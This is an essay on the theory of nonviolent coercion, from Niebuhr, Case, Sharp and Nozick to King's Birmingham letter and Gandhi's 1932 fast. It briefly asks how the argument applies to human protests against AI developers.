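# Nonviolent coercion from Niebuhr's Moral Man and Immoral Society to King's Letter from Birmingham Jail, and its bearing on protests against AI developers

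## Niebuhr in 1932, King in 1963, and the ideas they shared

Nonviolent coercion means making a group act against its will by withholding cooperation from it or obstructing it, without intending to destroy life or property. Boycotts, strikes and the refusal to pay taxes are familiar forms. Two American texts contain much of the modern argument for it. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), the Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued that dominant groups yield to pressure and not to moral appeal alone. Martin Luther King Jr., a Baptist minister and the best-known leader of the movement against racial segregation in the American South, cited Niebuhr in his 1963 *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, an open letter explaining why Black citizens could not wait for white goodwill.

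### Niebuhr before the book

Niebuhr (1892–1971) grew up in Missouri and Illinois, the son of a German immigrant pastor, and studied at Yale. In 1915 his denomination appointed him to Bethel Evangelical Church in Detroit, where he stayed for thirteen years. Patterson, in *The Making of a Christian Realist*, treats that parish as the place where Niebuhr's ideas took shape. Detroit's population tripled to 1.5 million during those years, and the city became the centre of the American car industry. On his pastoral rounds, Niebuhr met people who lived under the labour policies that Henry Ford justified on humanitarian grounds. In his diary, he described a sick man in his mid-fifties with no friends in the city, who had lost his job before he fell ill and would struggle to find another. Niebuhr also let unions hold rallies in his church when other halls turned them away.

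Niebuhr had arrived in Detroit as a believer in the Social Gospel, a Protestant movement that hoped to reform unjust institutions by persuading the men who ran them to live by the Sermon on the Mount. This approach is a form of moral suasion, which means trying to change what a group does by appealing to reason and conscience alone. Niebuhr preached it but came to think it did not work. He later wrote that the moral homilies he and other ministers delivered in Detroit "did not change human actions or attitudes in any problem of collective behavior", though he allowed that they might have done some good in private life.

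Niebuhr had also supported the First World War, then regretted it and become a pacifist. In 1928 he left Detroit to teach at Union Theological Seminary in New York, and two years later he ran for Congress as a Socialist. From 1931 to 1932 he chaired the Fellowship of Reconciliation, the leading pacifist organisation in the country.

Historians disagree about when Niebuhr left the Fellowship, and the date affects how to read the book. *Niebuhr, Reinhold*, an encyclopedia entry from Stanford University's King Institute, dates his break with the movement to 1933 and links it to the book's publication. Danielson (2003), in *In My Extremity I Turned to Gandhi*, says he resigned in 1934, and Peerman (1984), in *Breadlines and Storm Clouds*, says early 1934. The surrounding events fit the later date better. According to *Race and the Problem of Pacifism in the United States*, the Fellowship fired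 Howard Kester, its organiser in the South, late in 1933 because he was working with strikers who kept guns for self-defence. In February 1934, people who had resigned from the Fellowship set up a committee to support work like Kester's. Niebuhr was its chair and Kester its southern field secretary, according to NCpedia's *Committee for Economic and Racial Justice*.

So Niebuhr most likely resigned in the first weeks of 1934, more than a year after the book came out. He had doubts before he resigned, which would explain the earlier date. But when he wrote *Moral Man and Immoral Society*, he still belonged to a pacifist body he had recently chaired, and some of the book's first critics had thought of him as an ally.

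### The thesis that groups are less moral than individuals

Niebuhr stated his thesis in the introduction to *Moral Man and Immoral Society*. Individuals can consider interests other than their own and sometimes put another person's advantage first, but nations, classes and races find this much harder, if they can do it at all. He argued that this difference justifies political methods that anyone with a purely personal ethic will always find embarrassing. When one large group exploits another, Niebuhr held, it will keep its position until an opposing power dislodges it, so the weaker group needs power of its own before it can expect justice. He thought more intelligence and goodwill might make social conflict less brutal but would not abolish it.

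In the introduction to *Moral Man and Immoral Society*, Niebuhr argued that groups behave worse than their members partly because they have less self-control. They are less able than individuals to think about their impulses and check them, to see their own conduct from the outside, and to understand what others need. King later copied this passage into a student essay, *Reinhold Niebuhr’s Ethical Dualism* (King Institute). In Niebuhr's view, natural impulse largely holds a nation or class together, and its members struggle to build a force of reason strong enough to govern that impulse. Ambitions and fears that each member might restrain alone also become bolder and have more effect when many people share them and act on them at once. Niebuhr called this group selfishness collective egoism and held that it was stronger and less checked than the selfishness of individuals. He conceded in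 the same introduction that his title put the contrast between individuals and groups "too unqualifiedly". Years later, Patterson reports, he joked that "Immoral Man and Even More Immoral Society" would have been more accurate.

Niebuhr claims that groups behave worse than individuals, which does not require individuals to be good. He expected to find some generous employers and sympathetic white voters, so they don't count against his claim. It would count against his claim if a dominant group gave up a substantial advantage because somebody had convinced it that it should.

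Many of his fellow Protestants hoped for that. *The Christian Century*, a liberal weekly that listed Niebuhr as a contributing editor, responded to the Depression in March 1931 by asking for "the voluntary liquidation of the competitive system". The next year, as Peerman relates, its editors proposed a "Disinterested Party" that would run no candidates but would draw up a platform for the good of the whole country and endorse any major-party politician who accepted it. Niebuhr called this "pure moonshine" because it ignored the economic basis of politics. The editors replied that he had misunderstood them, and in August 1933 they were still writing about the church's task of persuading its members to give up profits voluntarily.

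Niebuhr used the word "disinherited" for groups whom a society denies a fair share of its power, wealth and rights. He had in mind industrial workers and Black Americans. He wrote that white America would not grant Black Americans equal rights unless it was forced to, however many individual whites took up their cause.

Black Americans were a small minority, and their opponents controlled the police, the courts and most of the guns, so the practical question was what kind of force they could use. This question drew the interest of Niebuhr, a theologian in New York, to India. Mohandas Gandhi had organised Indian residents of South Africa against discriminatory laws and had then become the leading figure in India's campaign for independence from Britain. His followers boycotted British cloth, left government posts and refused to pay taxes. In 1930 he walked to the coast to make salt in defiance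 of a British monopoly, and tens of thousands of Indians went to jail in the campaign that followed. The outcome was still undecided when Niebuhr's book appeared, but Indians were putting the empire under real strain, largely without weapons.

American Protestants already admired Gandhi, though chiefly as a holy man. The *Century*'s editors saw him as an embodiment of the Sermon on the Mount, and John Haynes Holmes, a frequent contributor, annoyed some readers by calling him "the Christ of modern times". But Gandhi's methods made pacifists uneasy. Danielson writes that they feared boycotts and civil disobedience lacked the love and goodwill that made social redemption possible. Niebuhr valued the pressure these methods exerted, which was what troubled the pacifists. His charge that pacifism was impotent against injustice helped to change their minds. In Danielson's account, American pacifists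 began to reassess Gandhi's methods only after Niebuhr and other critics had made this charge, and by the 1940s they were using nonviolent direct action against segregation.

### King in Birmingham, April 1963

King (1929–1968) first encountered Niebuhr's work in 1949, as a student at Crozer Theological Seminary in Pennsylvania. He took a doctorate at Boston University, became a pastor in Montgomery, Alabama, and led the boycott of that city's segregated buses in 1955 and 1956. He and Niebuhr stayed on good terms from a distance. King inscribed a copy of his book about the boycott to Niebuhr in 1958, and in 1965 he invited him to join the voting-rights march from Selma to Montgomery. According to the King Institute, Niebuhr telegraphed that only a severe stroke kept him away. In 1967, Niebuhr publicly defended King's decision to speak against the Vietnam War.

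By 1963 King was president of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, a network of some eighty-five organisations. Its affiliate in Birmingham, Alabama, led by the minister Fred Shuttlesworth, had asked him to stand ready for a campaign there. King thought Birmingham was probably the most thoroughly segregated city in the United States. In September 1962 its merchants had promised, among other things, to remove the humiliating racial signs from their stores, and in exchange Shuttlesworth's group had agreed to stop demonstrating. A few signs came down briefly, then went back up.

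King and his colleagues planned their response for the Easter season, when losing Black customers would hurt the merchants more than at any time except Christmas. They postponed it for a mayoral election in March, and again for the run-off, because Eugene "Bull" Connor, the segregationist commissioner in charge of the police, was a candidate and they did not want to affect the vote. Connor lost the run-off to Albert Boutwell, and the demonstrations began the next day.

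A circuit judge then issued an injunction against parading, boycotting and picketing. King marched anyway on Good Friday, 12 April, and the police arrested him along with Shuttlesworth and Ralph Abernathy, King's closest colleague. The same day, a Birmingham newspaper published an open letter from eight white clergymen. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical organisation that has republished the exchange, lists them as two Episcopal bishops, two Methodist bishops, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, a rabbi, the moderator of a Presbyterian synod and the pastor of the First Baptist Church. King read the letter in his cell and began his answer in the margins of the newspaper.

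None of the eight was defending segregation. In January, they and three others had signed *The White Ministers’ Law and Order Statement* (1963), which was aimed at white resistance to desegregation. Federal courts were about to order some Alabama schools and colleges to desegregate. The signers told opponents that they could challenge the rulings in court but should obey them in the meantime, and added that nothing in the region's religious or political traditions sanctioned hatred or violence. Signing the statement took some courage in Alabama that winter. The historian S. Jonathan Bass, whose book on the eight men is cited by The Gospel Coalition, found that some of them had worked for racial justice and that King's public criticism hurt them.

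In April they applied the same rule to the other side. They called the demonstrations "unwise and untimely" and said that outsiders were partly leading them, and that even technically peaceful actions could incite hatred and violence. They asked Black residents to withdraw their support from the protests and to press their case in the courts and in talks among local leaders, "and not in the streets". They praised the police for staying calm so far and asked them to continue. Their point about timing had some force, because the city had just rejected Connor and a new mayor had not had a chance to show what he would do.

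King's reply, dated 16 April, runs to nearly seven thousand words. He agreed that negotiation was the goal but denied that it would happen without pressure, citing the merchants' broken promise as evidence. He granted that the new mayor, Boutwell, was a much gentler person than Connor. But Boutwell was also a segregationist with a status quo to maintain, and King argued that he would not see reason "without pressure from devotees of civil rights". Niebuhr would have recognised the point that the mayor's personal decency, though real, determined very little of what his administration would do. King likewise addressed the clergymen as men of genuine goodwill while refusing to do as they asked.

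King then wrote that the movement had not made a single gain without determined legal and nonviolent pressure, and that privileged groups seldom gave up their privileges voluntarily. Individuals might see the moral light and change course, he added, but Niebuhr had reminded everyone that "groups tend to be more immoral than individuals". King credited Niebuhr only with that last claim. He presented the statement about privilege as historical fact and the one about gains as the movement's own experience, so his argument for refusing to wait rested on more than a theologian's authority.

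Since 2023, protesters have demanded that companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI stop developing more capable AI models. These companies have a great deal to lose by agreeing. Does Niebuhr's case for coercion extend to people who fear what a technology may do to everyone, and do those people have any power that the companies could not ignore?

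## What nonviolent coercion is, and how it differs from persuasion and nonresistance

Niebuhr admired Gandhi's methods but thought Gandhi misdescribed how they worked. In the ninth chapter of *Moral Man and Immoral Society*, Niebuhr classed them as noncooperation, the withdrawal of things an opponent depends on, such as taxes, trade or labour. He pointed out that refusal, though it looks passive, restricts the opponent's freedom and can stop it from doing what it wants.

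Nonviolent coercion can also do serious damage. A long boycott may take away a community's livelihood and eventually cause deaths, and a strike in a vital service may endanger everyone who relies on it. Noncooperation can also harm innocent people. Niebuhr's example was the cotton spinners of Lancashire, in northern England, whom Gandhi's boycott of British cloth impoverished although they bore little responsibility for the British Empire. In Niebuhr's account, only intention separates this harm from violence, because people who use noncooperation do not seek the destruction, even if they cannot avoid it.

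Niebuhr's distinction works for deaths, burnt buildings and wrecked machinery, but not for lost income. People who boycott a shop usually intend the owner to lose money, because the losses are their means of changing what the owner does. Even the Lancashire spinners are a doubtful case. If Indians hoped that hardship there would push British politicians towards concessions, the hardship was part of the method.

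Earlier in the book, Niebuhr wrote that once we accept coercion as a necessary part of social life, "we can make no absolute distinctions between nonviolent and violent types of coercion". An essay in Modern Age, a conservative quarterly, quotes the passage as evidence of a "radically utilitarian" ethics. But Niebuhr did think the practical differences were large, and they were part of his reason for recommending nonviolence to Black Americans.

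Gandhi called his method satyagraha, which he translated as "truth-force" or "soul-force" and contrasted with the "body-force" of violence. Niebuhr replied that a refusal is physical coercion, not a spiritual force, if it physically limits what other people can do. He thought Gandhi was confusing nonresistance, which means not opposing wrongdoing with any force or pressure, with nonviolent resistance, which means actively opposing it without violence. Gandhi had named as the purest examples of soul-force Jesus, Daniel and Socrates, none of whom organised a boycott. Niebuhr found the confusion pardonable in someone trying to be both a saint and a statesman, and acknowledged that Gandhi had never committed himself to pure nonresistance.

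Some of Gandhi's sympathisers came to agree that his method was coercive. Krishnalal Shridharani, whose book *War Without Violence* became a manual for American pacifists, concluded that satyagraha contained an element of coercion despite Gandhi's denials. He preferred to call it "compulsion", because "coercion" suggested revenge to some people. In *Introduction to Non-Violence*, a pamphlet for the Pacifist Research Bureau, Paullin (1944) arranged positions on a scale from hateful violence to active love. He put satyagraha one step closer to love than ordinary boycotts and strikes, arguing that actions that look alike from outside can differ in spirit. Protesters can differ in this way, but a merchant who loses the same sales is under the same pressure whatever their spirit.

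### How an opponent gives in

Niebuhr cited the sociologist Clarence Marsh Case, who had used the phrase "nonviolent coercion" as a book title nine years earlier. Case began *Non-Violent Coercion* (1923) as a study of passive resistance, the practice of Quakers, Mennonites and other sects that refused to fight and accepted the consequences. By the time he finished, Gandhi's followers were leaving government schools and boycotting courts across India. Case saw that strikes, boycotts and noncooperation were as nonviolent as the Quakers' conduct but worked differently.

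Case argued that anyone who resists other people or tries to change their conduct has only three methods: persuasion, nonviolent coercion and violence. Persuasion convinces people, either through argument or through suffering, as when persecutors feel admiration or remorse after watching someone endure punishment without hitting back. In nonviolent coercion, the opponent gives in without being convinced. Case described an employer whose workers will strike unless he stops buying raw materials from non-union suppliers. The employer sees nothing wrong with his suppliers and does not want his factory to stand idle, but he has to choose. Whichever he picks, Case wrote, he is "non-violently coerced it is true, but coerced nevertheless".

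Case's distinction between persuasion and coercion is incomplete. He defined persuasion as convincing people that a course of action is right or that it is expedient, but an employer who gives in to a strike has also concluded that giving in is expedient. The difference must lie in who made it expedient. An adviser who tells a merchant that serving Black customers would increase his sales is pointing out an existing advantage, while customers who boycott his store until he agrees to serve them are creating the reason for him to agree.

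By this standard, Gandhi's campaigns were coercive from early on. In 1919 his followers pledged to disobey new laws against sedition, without violence, until the government withdrew them. Case called the pledge explicitly nonviolent and implicitly coercive, since its purpose was to make the government act against its own judgement. In 1921 Gandhi openly described noncooperation as a religious and strictly moral movement that "deliberately aims at the overthrow of the Government".

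Case thought nonviolent coercion had a built-in safeguard against careless use. Strikers lose wages, boycotters go without goods, and both usually need the public's support to win. These demands also made it hard to sustain, and he observed that long campaigns tended to fade into apathy or break out in violence. He concluded that people who could vote should rely mainly on voting and use nonviolent coercion in the meantime. That advice was of little use to most Black Southerners in 1923, because state laws and intimidation kept them from voting.

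The American political scientist Gene Sharp later drew finer distinctions. Martin (2013), in *The Politics of Gene Sharp*, describes him as building on Gandhi's work but giving nonviolent action a pragmatic rationale. Sharp was interested in how a campaign succeeds, and he identified four ways:

- In conversion, opponents change their minds and come to want what the protesters want.
- In accommodation, opponents still disagree and could still hold out, but decide that giving in is the better choice.
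- In nonviolent coercion, opponents want to hold out but have lost the ability to do so, for instance because officials and soldiers no longer obey them.
- In disintegration, the opponents' organisation or government falls apart, and nobody is left to give in.

The last was added later to a list of three. In *How Nonviolent Struggle Works*, Sharp called it the most important change in a 1997 edition of that text.

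Sharp used "nonviolent coercion" more narrowly than Case and Niebuhr did, only for cases where the opponent has lost control and can no longer refuse. Case's employer could let the factory stand idle, so if he gives in, Sharp would call it accommodation. Most successful boycotts end this way, with an opponent who could have held out but found it too expensive. Case and Niebuhr would say these opponents were coerced too, and their broader sense suits an argument about whether pressure is necessary. But an opponent who can still refuse will compare the harm from the protest with the harm from granting the demand, so a campaign that relies on accommodation has to make refusing worse for him than agreeing.

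### Whether a shopper who stops buying coerces anyone

Philosophers have examined coercion closely since 1969, when Robert Nozick published the analysis that most later writers start from. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets it out in slightly simplified form, P coerces Q if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing some act, A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
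4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

Suppose that Q is the owner of a department store and A is the act of refusing to serve Black customers at its lunch counter. A shopper who goes elsewhere for lower prices isn't coercing the owner, because she makes no demand. If she announces that she will stay away until the owner serves everyone, she meets the first two conditions. If the owner ignores her, the fifth condition isn't met, and on Nozick's analysis she has only attempted coercion.

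The third condition is the hardest to apply, because threats and offers have the same structure. "I won't shop here unless you change your policy" and "I'll shop here if you change your policy" commit the shopper to the same conduct. To tell a threat from an offer, philosophers compare the outcome that Q likes less, here the loss of a customer, with a baseline. P has made a threat if that outcome leaves Q worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it doesn't. Nozick took the baseline to be the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen.

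If the baseline is what usually happens, the shopper is making a threat, because she has bought from the store for years and the owner would be worse off without her. If the baseline is what ought to happen, she is making an offer, because nobody owes a store their business. According to *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used a similar case against Nozick. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. A shopper who sets a new condition for buying from a store is doing much the same thing.

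Nozick's best-known example shows why expectations alone are not enough to set the baseline. A slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip today's beating if the slave performs some task. Compared with what usually happens, this is an offer, but almost everyone would call it a threat because the owner had no right to beat the slave. Nozick concluded that when the expected baseline and the moral baseline give different answers, we should use the one the recipient of the proposal prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, which has no beatings, so the proposal is a threat.

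Under Nozick's rule, a shopper who threatens a boycott is coercing the store owner, because the owner prefers the baseline in which his customers keep coming. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* is the standard work on the subject, would disagree. He held that a proposal is coercive only if it would leave its recipients worse off than they ought to be, which often means violating a right, and if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. The owner has no right to anyone's custom, so the boycott fails the first requirement even if it is about to bankrupt him.

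For an argument about when pressure is justified, the expected baseline is more useful, because it lets us call a boycott coercive without criticizing it. With a moral baseline, people have to settle who is in the right before they can tell whether there is any coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this makes it hard to describe justified coercion, such as ordinary law enforcement. Niebuhr wanted to ask when the disinherited may coerce, and under Wertheimer's definition that question would hardly arise for a boycott. Case, too, used the word without implying a moral judgement. He cited a dictionary definition of coercion as making someone act against his will by physical or moral force, and a Catholic priest's view that enforcing demands through a strike is morally neutral in itself.

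The expected baseline is seriously biased, however, because it starts from the existing arrangement, no matter how unjust. By that measure, a store that has always turned Black customers away from its lunch counter imposes no new loss on them, but a boycott imposes one on the store, so the protesters seem to be the only people applying pressure. The baseline helps explain how a protest works, but not who wronged whom first.

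It would also count trivial pressure as coercion without some allowance for scale. Wertheimer's second requirement helps here, even for someone who rejects the first. A department store owner can easily ignore one absent shopper. Thousands of absent shoppers in the weeks before Easter may leave the owner no sensible alternative to giving in, so together they can coerce even though each has every right to stay away.

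### Marches, strikes and blockades

A march doesn't take anything away from its target. Marchers show how many they are and how strongly they feel, and if the police attack them and they don't fight back, they may persuade by suffering, as Case described. The sociologist Edward Ross wrote in his introduction to Case's book that nonviolent disobedience wins mostly by gaining the sympathy of onlookers and less by touching the conscience of those in power. Onlookers may then vote differently or join a boycott, so a march can persuade one group to coerce another. A march can also be coercive itself if it keeps customers away from shops or fills the jails. Case thought that Indian protesters who sought arrest and refused bail in 1921 were probably trying to overload the prisons.

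A strike counts as coercion in Niebuhr's sense because it leaves the employer worse off than expected. Whether it also leaves the employer worse off than it ought to be depends on what the workers have promised. If their contract has run out, the employer has no claim on their labour. Other people may have a claim to the service of a hospital or a power station, and a strike there may wrong them even if it does not wrong the employer.

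The moral baseline is less favorable to protesters who refuse to pay taxes. A legitimate government has a right to its taxes, so withholding them leaves it worse off than it ought to be. Gandhi argued that the British government in India had "forfeited all title to respect or support", and the British disagreed. The moral test can't be applied here until the dispute behind the protest, over whether the government is legitimate, is settled.

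Blockades differ from boycotts and strikes because the protesters obstruct people instead of withholding something of their own. A person who sits across a factory gate stops workers, suppliers and customers from dealing with the factory even if they want to. Since a factory owner normally has a right to use the gate, a blockade leaves the owner worse off on either baseline. If the losses are heavy enough, even Wertheimer would have to call it coercive, though it might still be justified. Nozick's analysis covers only threats, so it would apply to a blockade with a demand attached but not to one that only keeps trucks out. Older accounts cover both kinds. In 1966, for example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas counted it as coercion to physically prevent a person from doing what he wants to do and otherwise could.

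Boycotts and strikes are easier to defend than blockades because participants are withholding their own money or labor. But only customers can boycott and only workers can strike, so protesters who supply nothing the target needs have to win over people who do. If they can't, they are left with marches, obstruction and fasting.

### Gandhi's fast of September 1932

A fast withholds nothing that the opponent depends on, so it does not fit Niebuhr's description of noncooperation. Case classed hunger strikes as persuasion through suffering, but thought they shaded into coercion because the hunger striker creates the suffering to present someone else with a dilemma. Whether a fast persuades or coerces depends largely on whom the faster wants to move. In April 1919 Gandhi fasted for seventy-two hours because some of his own supporters had rioted. They revered him and had already accepted his principles,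 so he was mainly appealing to their conscience. In 1932, by contrast, he fasted to defeat a measure that another group wanted.

Britain was then drawing up a new constitution for India, and Indian delegates in London had failed to agree on how to represent minorities in the provincial legislatures. One delegate, B. R. Ambedkar, was a lawyer and the leading spokesman for the Untouchables, the groups at the bottom of Hindu society. British officials called them the "depressed classes", and many now call themselves Dalits. Ambedkar wanted them to choose their own representatives because higher-caste Hindus would outvote them in ordinary constituencies.

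The British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, settled the matter in an award announced on 17 August 1932. Ambedkar reproduced its terms in *Gandhi and His Fast*. Untouchables who qualified to vote would have two votes, one in a general constituency alongside other Hindus and one in a special constituency where only they could vote. The special constituencies would end within twenty years.

Gandhi was in Yeravda prison, near Poona. In March he had warned the British government that he would fast to death if it gave Untouchables separate electorates. He believed these would split Hinduism and harm the Untouchables, who lived among higher-caste Hindus and depended on them. The day after the award, he wrote to MacDonald that from noon on 20 September he would take only water, with or without salt and soda, until the government withdrew the scheme. He had insisted in March that the fast was "not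 a method" but "part of my being". Yet he now set a date and a condition, and asked the government to publish his letters so that they would affect public opinion. He clearly expected the fast to put pressure on someone.

The pressure fell mainly on Ambedkar. Under MacDonald's award, the government would consider changes only if all the affected communities supported them, and it promised to recommend to Parliament any workable alternative they agreed on. So the British could save Gandhi's life without retreating from their own terms if Ambedkar gave up the separate electorates. Ambedkar began to compromise before the fast started. *Gandhi Amenable*, a newspaper dispatch of 21 September, reported that he met leaders of his community late on Monday night and that they drew up a scheme for joint electorates with safeguards. Gandhi began fasting at noon on Tuesday, and the authorities allowed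 him to hold talks in the jail, as another dispatch, *Gandhi Refuses*, reported.

The two sides agreed to the Poona Pact on 24 September. It gave the Untouchables more reserved seats than the award had, but they lost the separate electorates and the second vote, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's *Dr. Babasaheb Ambedkar (Vol. 9)*. Ambedkar later called the fast "the worst form of coercion against a helpless people". The News Minute's *The price of Poona Pact* quotes him and notes that he made his choice amid warnings of violence against Dalits.

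The historian Sujay Biswas, in *When Gandhi and Ambedkar came together to settle the Dalit question*, rejects the view that Gandhi blackmailed Ambedkar and describes the pact as the result of a negotiation. He is partly right, since both men gave ground. Gandhi had opposed special representation for Untouchables at the London conference, and now he accepted reserved seats. Negotiation and coercion often go together, however. Case's employer could negotiate terms with his workers, but he would be doing so because of the strike.

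On the baseline tests, Ambedkar has the stronger case. From 17 August his people could expect separate electorates. The fast meant he had to either give them up or keep them and face the anger that would follow Gandhi's death, and both options were worse than what he had expected. The moral baseline also supports him, because nobody should have to fear reprisals for keeping a legal safeguard. Gandhi's defenders can fairly reply that he did not threaten those reprisals and that other people would have carried them out. On a strict reading of Nozick's third condition, only consequences that Gandhi himself would bring about count, which leaves his own death. But Gandhi knew how much his death would matter to other Hindus, and he had asked for publicity. Ambedkar seems to have had no reasonable choice.

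Gandhi's fast worked because millions of people cared whether he lived, and most of them had more power than the Untouchables did. Niebuhr recommended nonviolent coercion to the disinherited, but Gandhi used it against the Untouchables, who were disinherited and far less powerful than he was. Protesters have since held hunger strikes outside the offices of AI companies, with a far smaller following than Gandhi had.

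## Niebuhr's argument for coercion by disinherited groups

Gandhi's fast defeated people far weaker than he was, so a group cannot justify its pressure simply by keeping it nonviolent. Niebuhr wanted to know who was applying the pressure and what they hoped to gain. He worked out his answer mainly in two chapters of *Moral Man and Immoral Society*. In the seventh he considered whether industrial workers could be right to start a revolution, and in the ninth he asked how groups could fight over their interests without destroying reason and goodwill between them. He did not number his premises, but there are five:

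1. Peace between unequal groups already depends on coercion by the stronger group, much of it hidden.
2. No method of pressure is wrong in itself, because only ill will is wrong in itself.
3. Equal justice is a higher goal than peace.
4. No tribunal is fully impartial when its own order is under threat.
5. Nonviolent methods do less damage than violent ones to reason and goodwill.

Niebuhr concluded that disinherited groups may coerce the groups that oppress them, and that a group with no hope of winning by force should coerce without violence.

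### The coercion inside an existing peace

Niebuhr thought that middle-class people who condemned violence by workers seldom noticed how much force protected their own position. He wrote that the defenders of special privilege used "more covert means of coercion" than workers had. In a city with no other jobs, an employer can coerce a worker without violence by threatening to dismiss him. If the worker is dismissed and falls behind on his rent, the police will evict him.

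In the segregated South, the coercion was easier to see. Police enforced segregated seating on buses, and mobs enforced many of the other rules. In *The Cross and the Lynching Tree*, the theologian James Cone writes that white Christians lynched nearly five thousand Black men and women between 1880 and 1940. He argues that the killers meant to terrify anyone who might otherwise defy the racial hierarchy.

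But fair societies rely on coercion too. Even the most equal countries enforce debts and collect taxes, so an arrangement isn't unjust just because force backs it. Niebuhr accepted this, so his first premise is useful mainly against people who accuse protesters of bringing force into a peaceful town. It doesn't show whether the protesters' force is any better than the force already there.

Modern Age describes Moral Man and Immoral Society as a manifesto of "radical pessimism", in which social groups live in perpetual warfare and only power can check power. Niebuhr raised much the same worry at the start of his ninth chapter, where he asked how people can avoid endless conflict and tyranny if they may use coercion to redeem society. He proposed keeping coercion to a minimum and reserving it for ends that people could defend by reason.

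Niebuhr considered equal justice the highest of those ends. He wrote that "equality is a higher social goal than peace", and described every peace of his day as "only an armistice within the existing disproportions of power". So he held that Indians under British rule, Black Americans and industrial workers had a stronger moral right to challenge their rulers than the rulers had to keep power by force.

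Under this ranking, peace alone is not a sufficient reason to leave an injustice in place. But the ranking does not settle how much peace a group may give up for a given gain in equality, so Niebuhr also had to compare consequences. Poor people often suffer most when order breaks down, and a small rise in wages would not be worth a civil war.

### Judging methods by their results

Niebuhr wrote in the seventh chapter that "nothing is intrinsically immoral except ill-will" and nothing is intrinsically good except goodwill. Motives are hard to see from outside, so he thought observers had to judge political action largely by its results. He admitted that "all moralists become pragmatists and utilitarians" when they look at historical situations.

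On this basis he refused to condemn revolution outright. If a season of violence could establish a just society and make it possible to preserve it, he saw "no purely ethical ground" for ruling the violence out. But he set a demanding standard for showing that violence could do this. Killing people or suppressing their freedom destroys something valuable immediately, and he insisted on weighing this loss against the good that revolutionaries hoped for later. If violence could be justified at all, it needed "the tempo of a surgeon's skill", and healing had to come soon afterwards.

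Critics can call this crude utilitarianism, a willingness to permit any cruelty for a large enough promised benefit. "Crude" is too strong, because Niebuhr aimed at equal justice rather than the greatest total happiness, and he counted lost lives and freedom as real harms. But the critics are right that his premise puts no act off limits. Suppose that revolutionaries kill a judge's children to frighten other judges, out of sincere goodwill towards humanity. Niebuhr could object that the killings would embitter the country and probably fail, but his premise gives him no grounds for calling them wrong regardless of the consequences. Immanuel Kant also held that only a good will is good without qualification, yet he defended strict duties that no expected benefit could override.

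People who defend boycotts need only a small part of the premise. Someone who thinks killing innocent people is always wrong can still believe that shopping elsewhere is not wrong in itself. Only a defense of the violence that Niebuhr declined to rule out requires the whole premise.

### Who decides that a group is disinherited

Niebuhr conceded that letting ends justify means is dangerous, because any group in a conflict can claim to be fighting for freedom and equality. "Society has no absolutely impartial tribunal which could judge such claims," he wrote. Courts and legislatures belong to the order that protesters are challenging and are least impartial when that order is in danger, so a disinherited group that waits for a fair hearing may never get one.

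The protesters are not impartial either. In 1932 Gandhi and Ambedkar each claimed, with reasons, to be defending the Untouchables. Niebuhr thought reason could at least identify the most obvious cases of disinheritance, even if it failed in complicated ones. He also placed some trust in outsiders. Americans sympathised with Indians against Britain, and Europeans with Black Americans, because they had less at stake. But he thought industrial workers had no neutral community to judge between them and their employers.

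Sympathy from abroad is a weak test, because it depends on newspapers and national rivalries as well as on the facts. Evidence about school spending is harder to dispute. Niebuhr mentioned that some states spent only a fraction as much on educating Black children as on educating white children. Anyone could check this from the states' accounts without deciding whose motives were purer.

Niebuhr's younger brother, H. Richard Niebuhr, who taught Christian ethics at Yale, drew a different lesson from the shortage of impartial judges. In March and April 1932, before the book appeared, the two men argued in The Christian Century about Japan's attack on China. Richard Niebuhr (1932), in *The grace of doing nothing*, wrote that Americans could do nothing constructive about the war for the time being. He thought that Japan was following America's example and that Americans' indignation was not wholly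 righteous. He wanted them to examine themselves and repent, trusting that God was already at work in events. He admitted that if God was absent from history, this would be "a very foolish inactivity".

In *Must we do nothing?*, Reinhold Niebuhr answered that people who wait for pure motives will never act. He argued that no nation would ever be good enough to save another by love alone, and that justice always involved "the assertion of right against right". He wrote that the hope of a just society without coercion was an illusion spread mainly among the comfortable classes. He proposed to dissuade Japan if possible and coerce it if necessary, without letting the coercion become violent.

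Reinhold also granted that his brother's position was closer to the gospel than his own. This was a large concession for a theologian, because he could no longer claim that pure Christian love requires coercion. He instead defended coercion as something people must accept if they take responsibility for society.

Richard's case for repentance is most persuasive when he applies it to onlookers who have committed similar wrongs, such as Americans condemning Japanese imperialism. It is much less persuasive as advice to victims. A Black sharecropper in Alabama had faults like anyone else, but he had not helped to create segregation, and his repentance would not have weakened it.

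### What nonviolence leaves intact

In *The only way into the kingdom of God*, Richard Niebuhr was just as doubtful about combining love with pressure, and called the attempt "hopeless compromise". He argued that self-assertion by one nation or class always provokes self-assertion in another and leads to war of one kind or another. Pacifism as a means of self-assertion was therefore "a different kind of war". He also warned that bringing pacifism into such a struggle would weaken whichever side was already weaker, and gave India, China and the working class as examples.

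Reinhold Niebuhr agreed that Gandhi was fighting the British and not merely appealing to them. But he thought it mattered a good deal whether the fight was violent, and in the ninth chapter of *Moral Man and Immoral Society* he explained what nonviolence could protect from the damage that conflict usually does.

Niebuhr argued that people who go to jail or take a beating without hitting back show their opponent that they aren't seeking revenge, because they endure more suffering than they cause. This takes some of the anger out of the dispute. He wanted protesters to rid their resentment of its selfish element as far as they could, but not to stop feeling it. He thought a Black American who resented injustice did more for his people's freedom than one who suffered it without emotion.

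That discipline would also help them separate individuals from the system they served. Niebuhr thought that William Lloyd Garrison, the abolitionist editor, had united the white South behind slavery by vilifying slaveholders, many of whom were good men by the standards they had inherited. Gandhi, in contrast, told Englishmen in India that he could condemn their system in the strongest terms without considering them bad. Niebuhr acknowledged that this approach was partly tactical. He wrote that a strictly impartial moralist would hold people responsible for the systems they maintain, but that their opponent is wiser not to insist on it.

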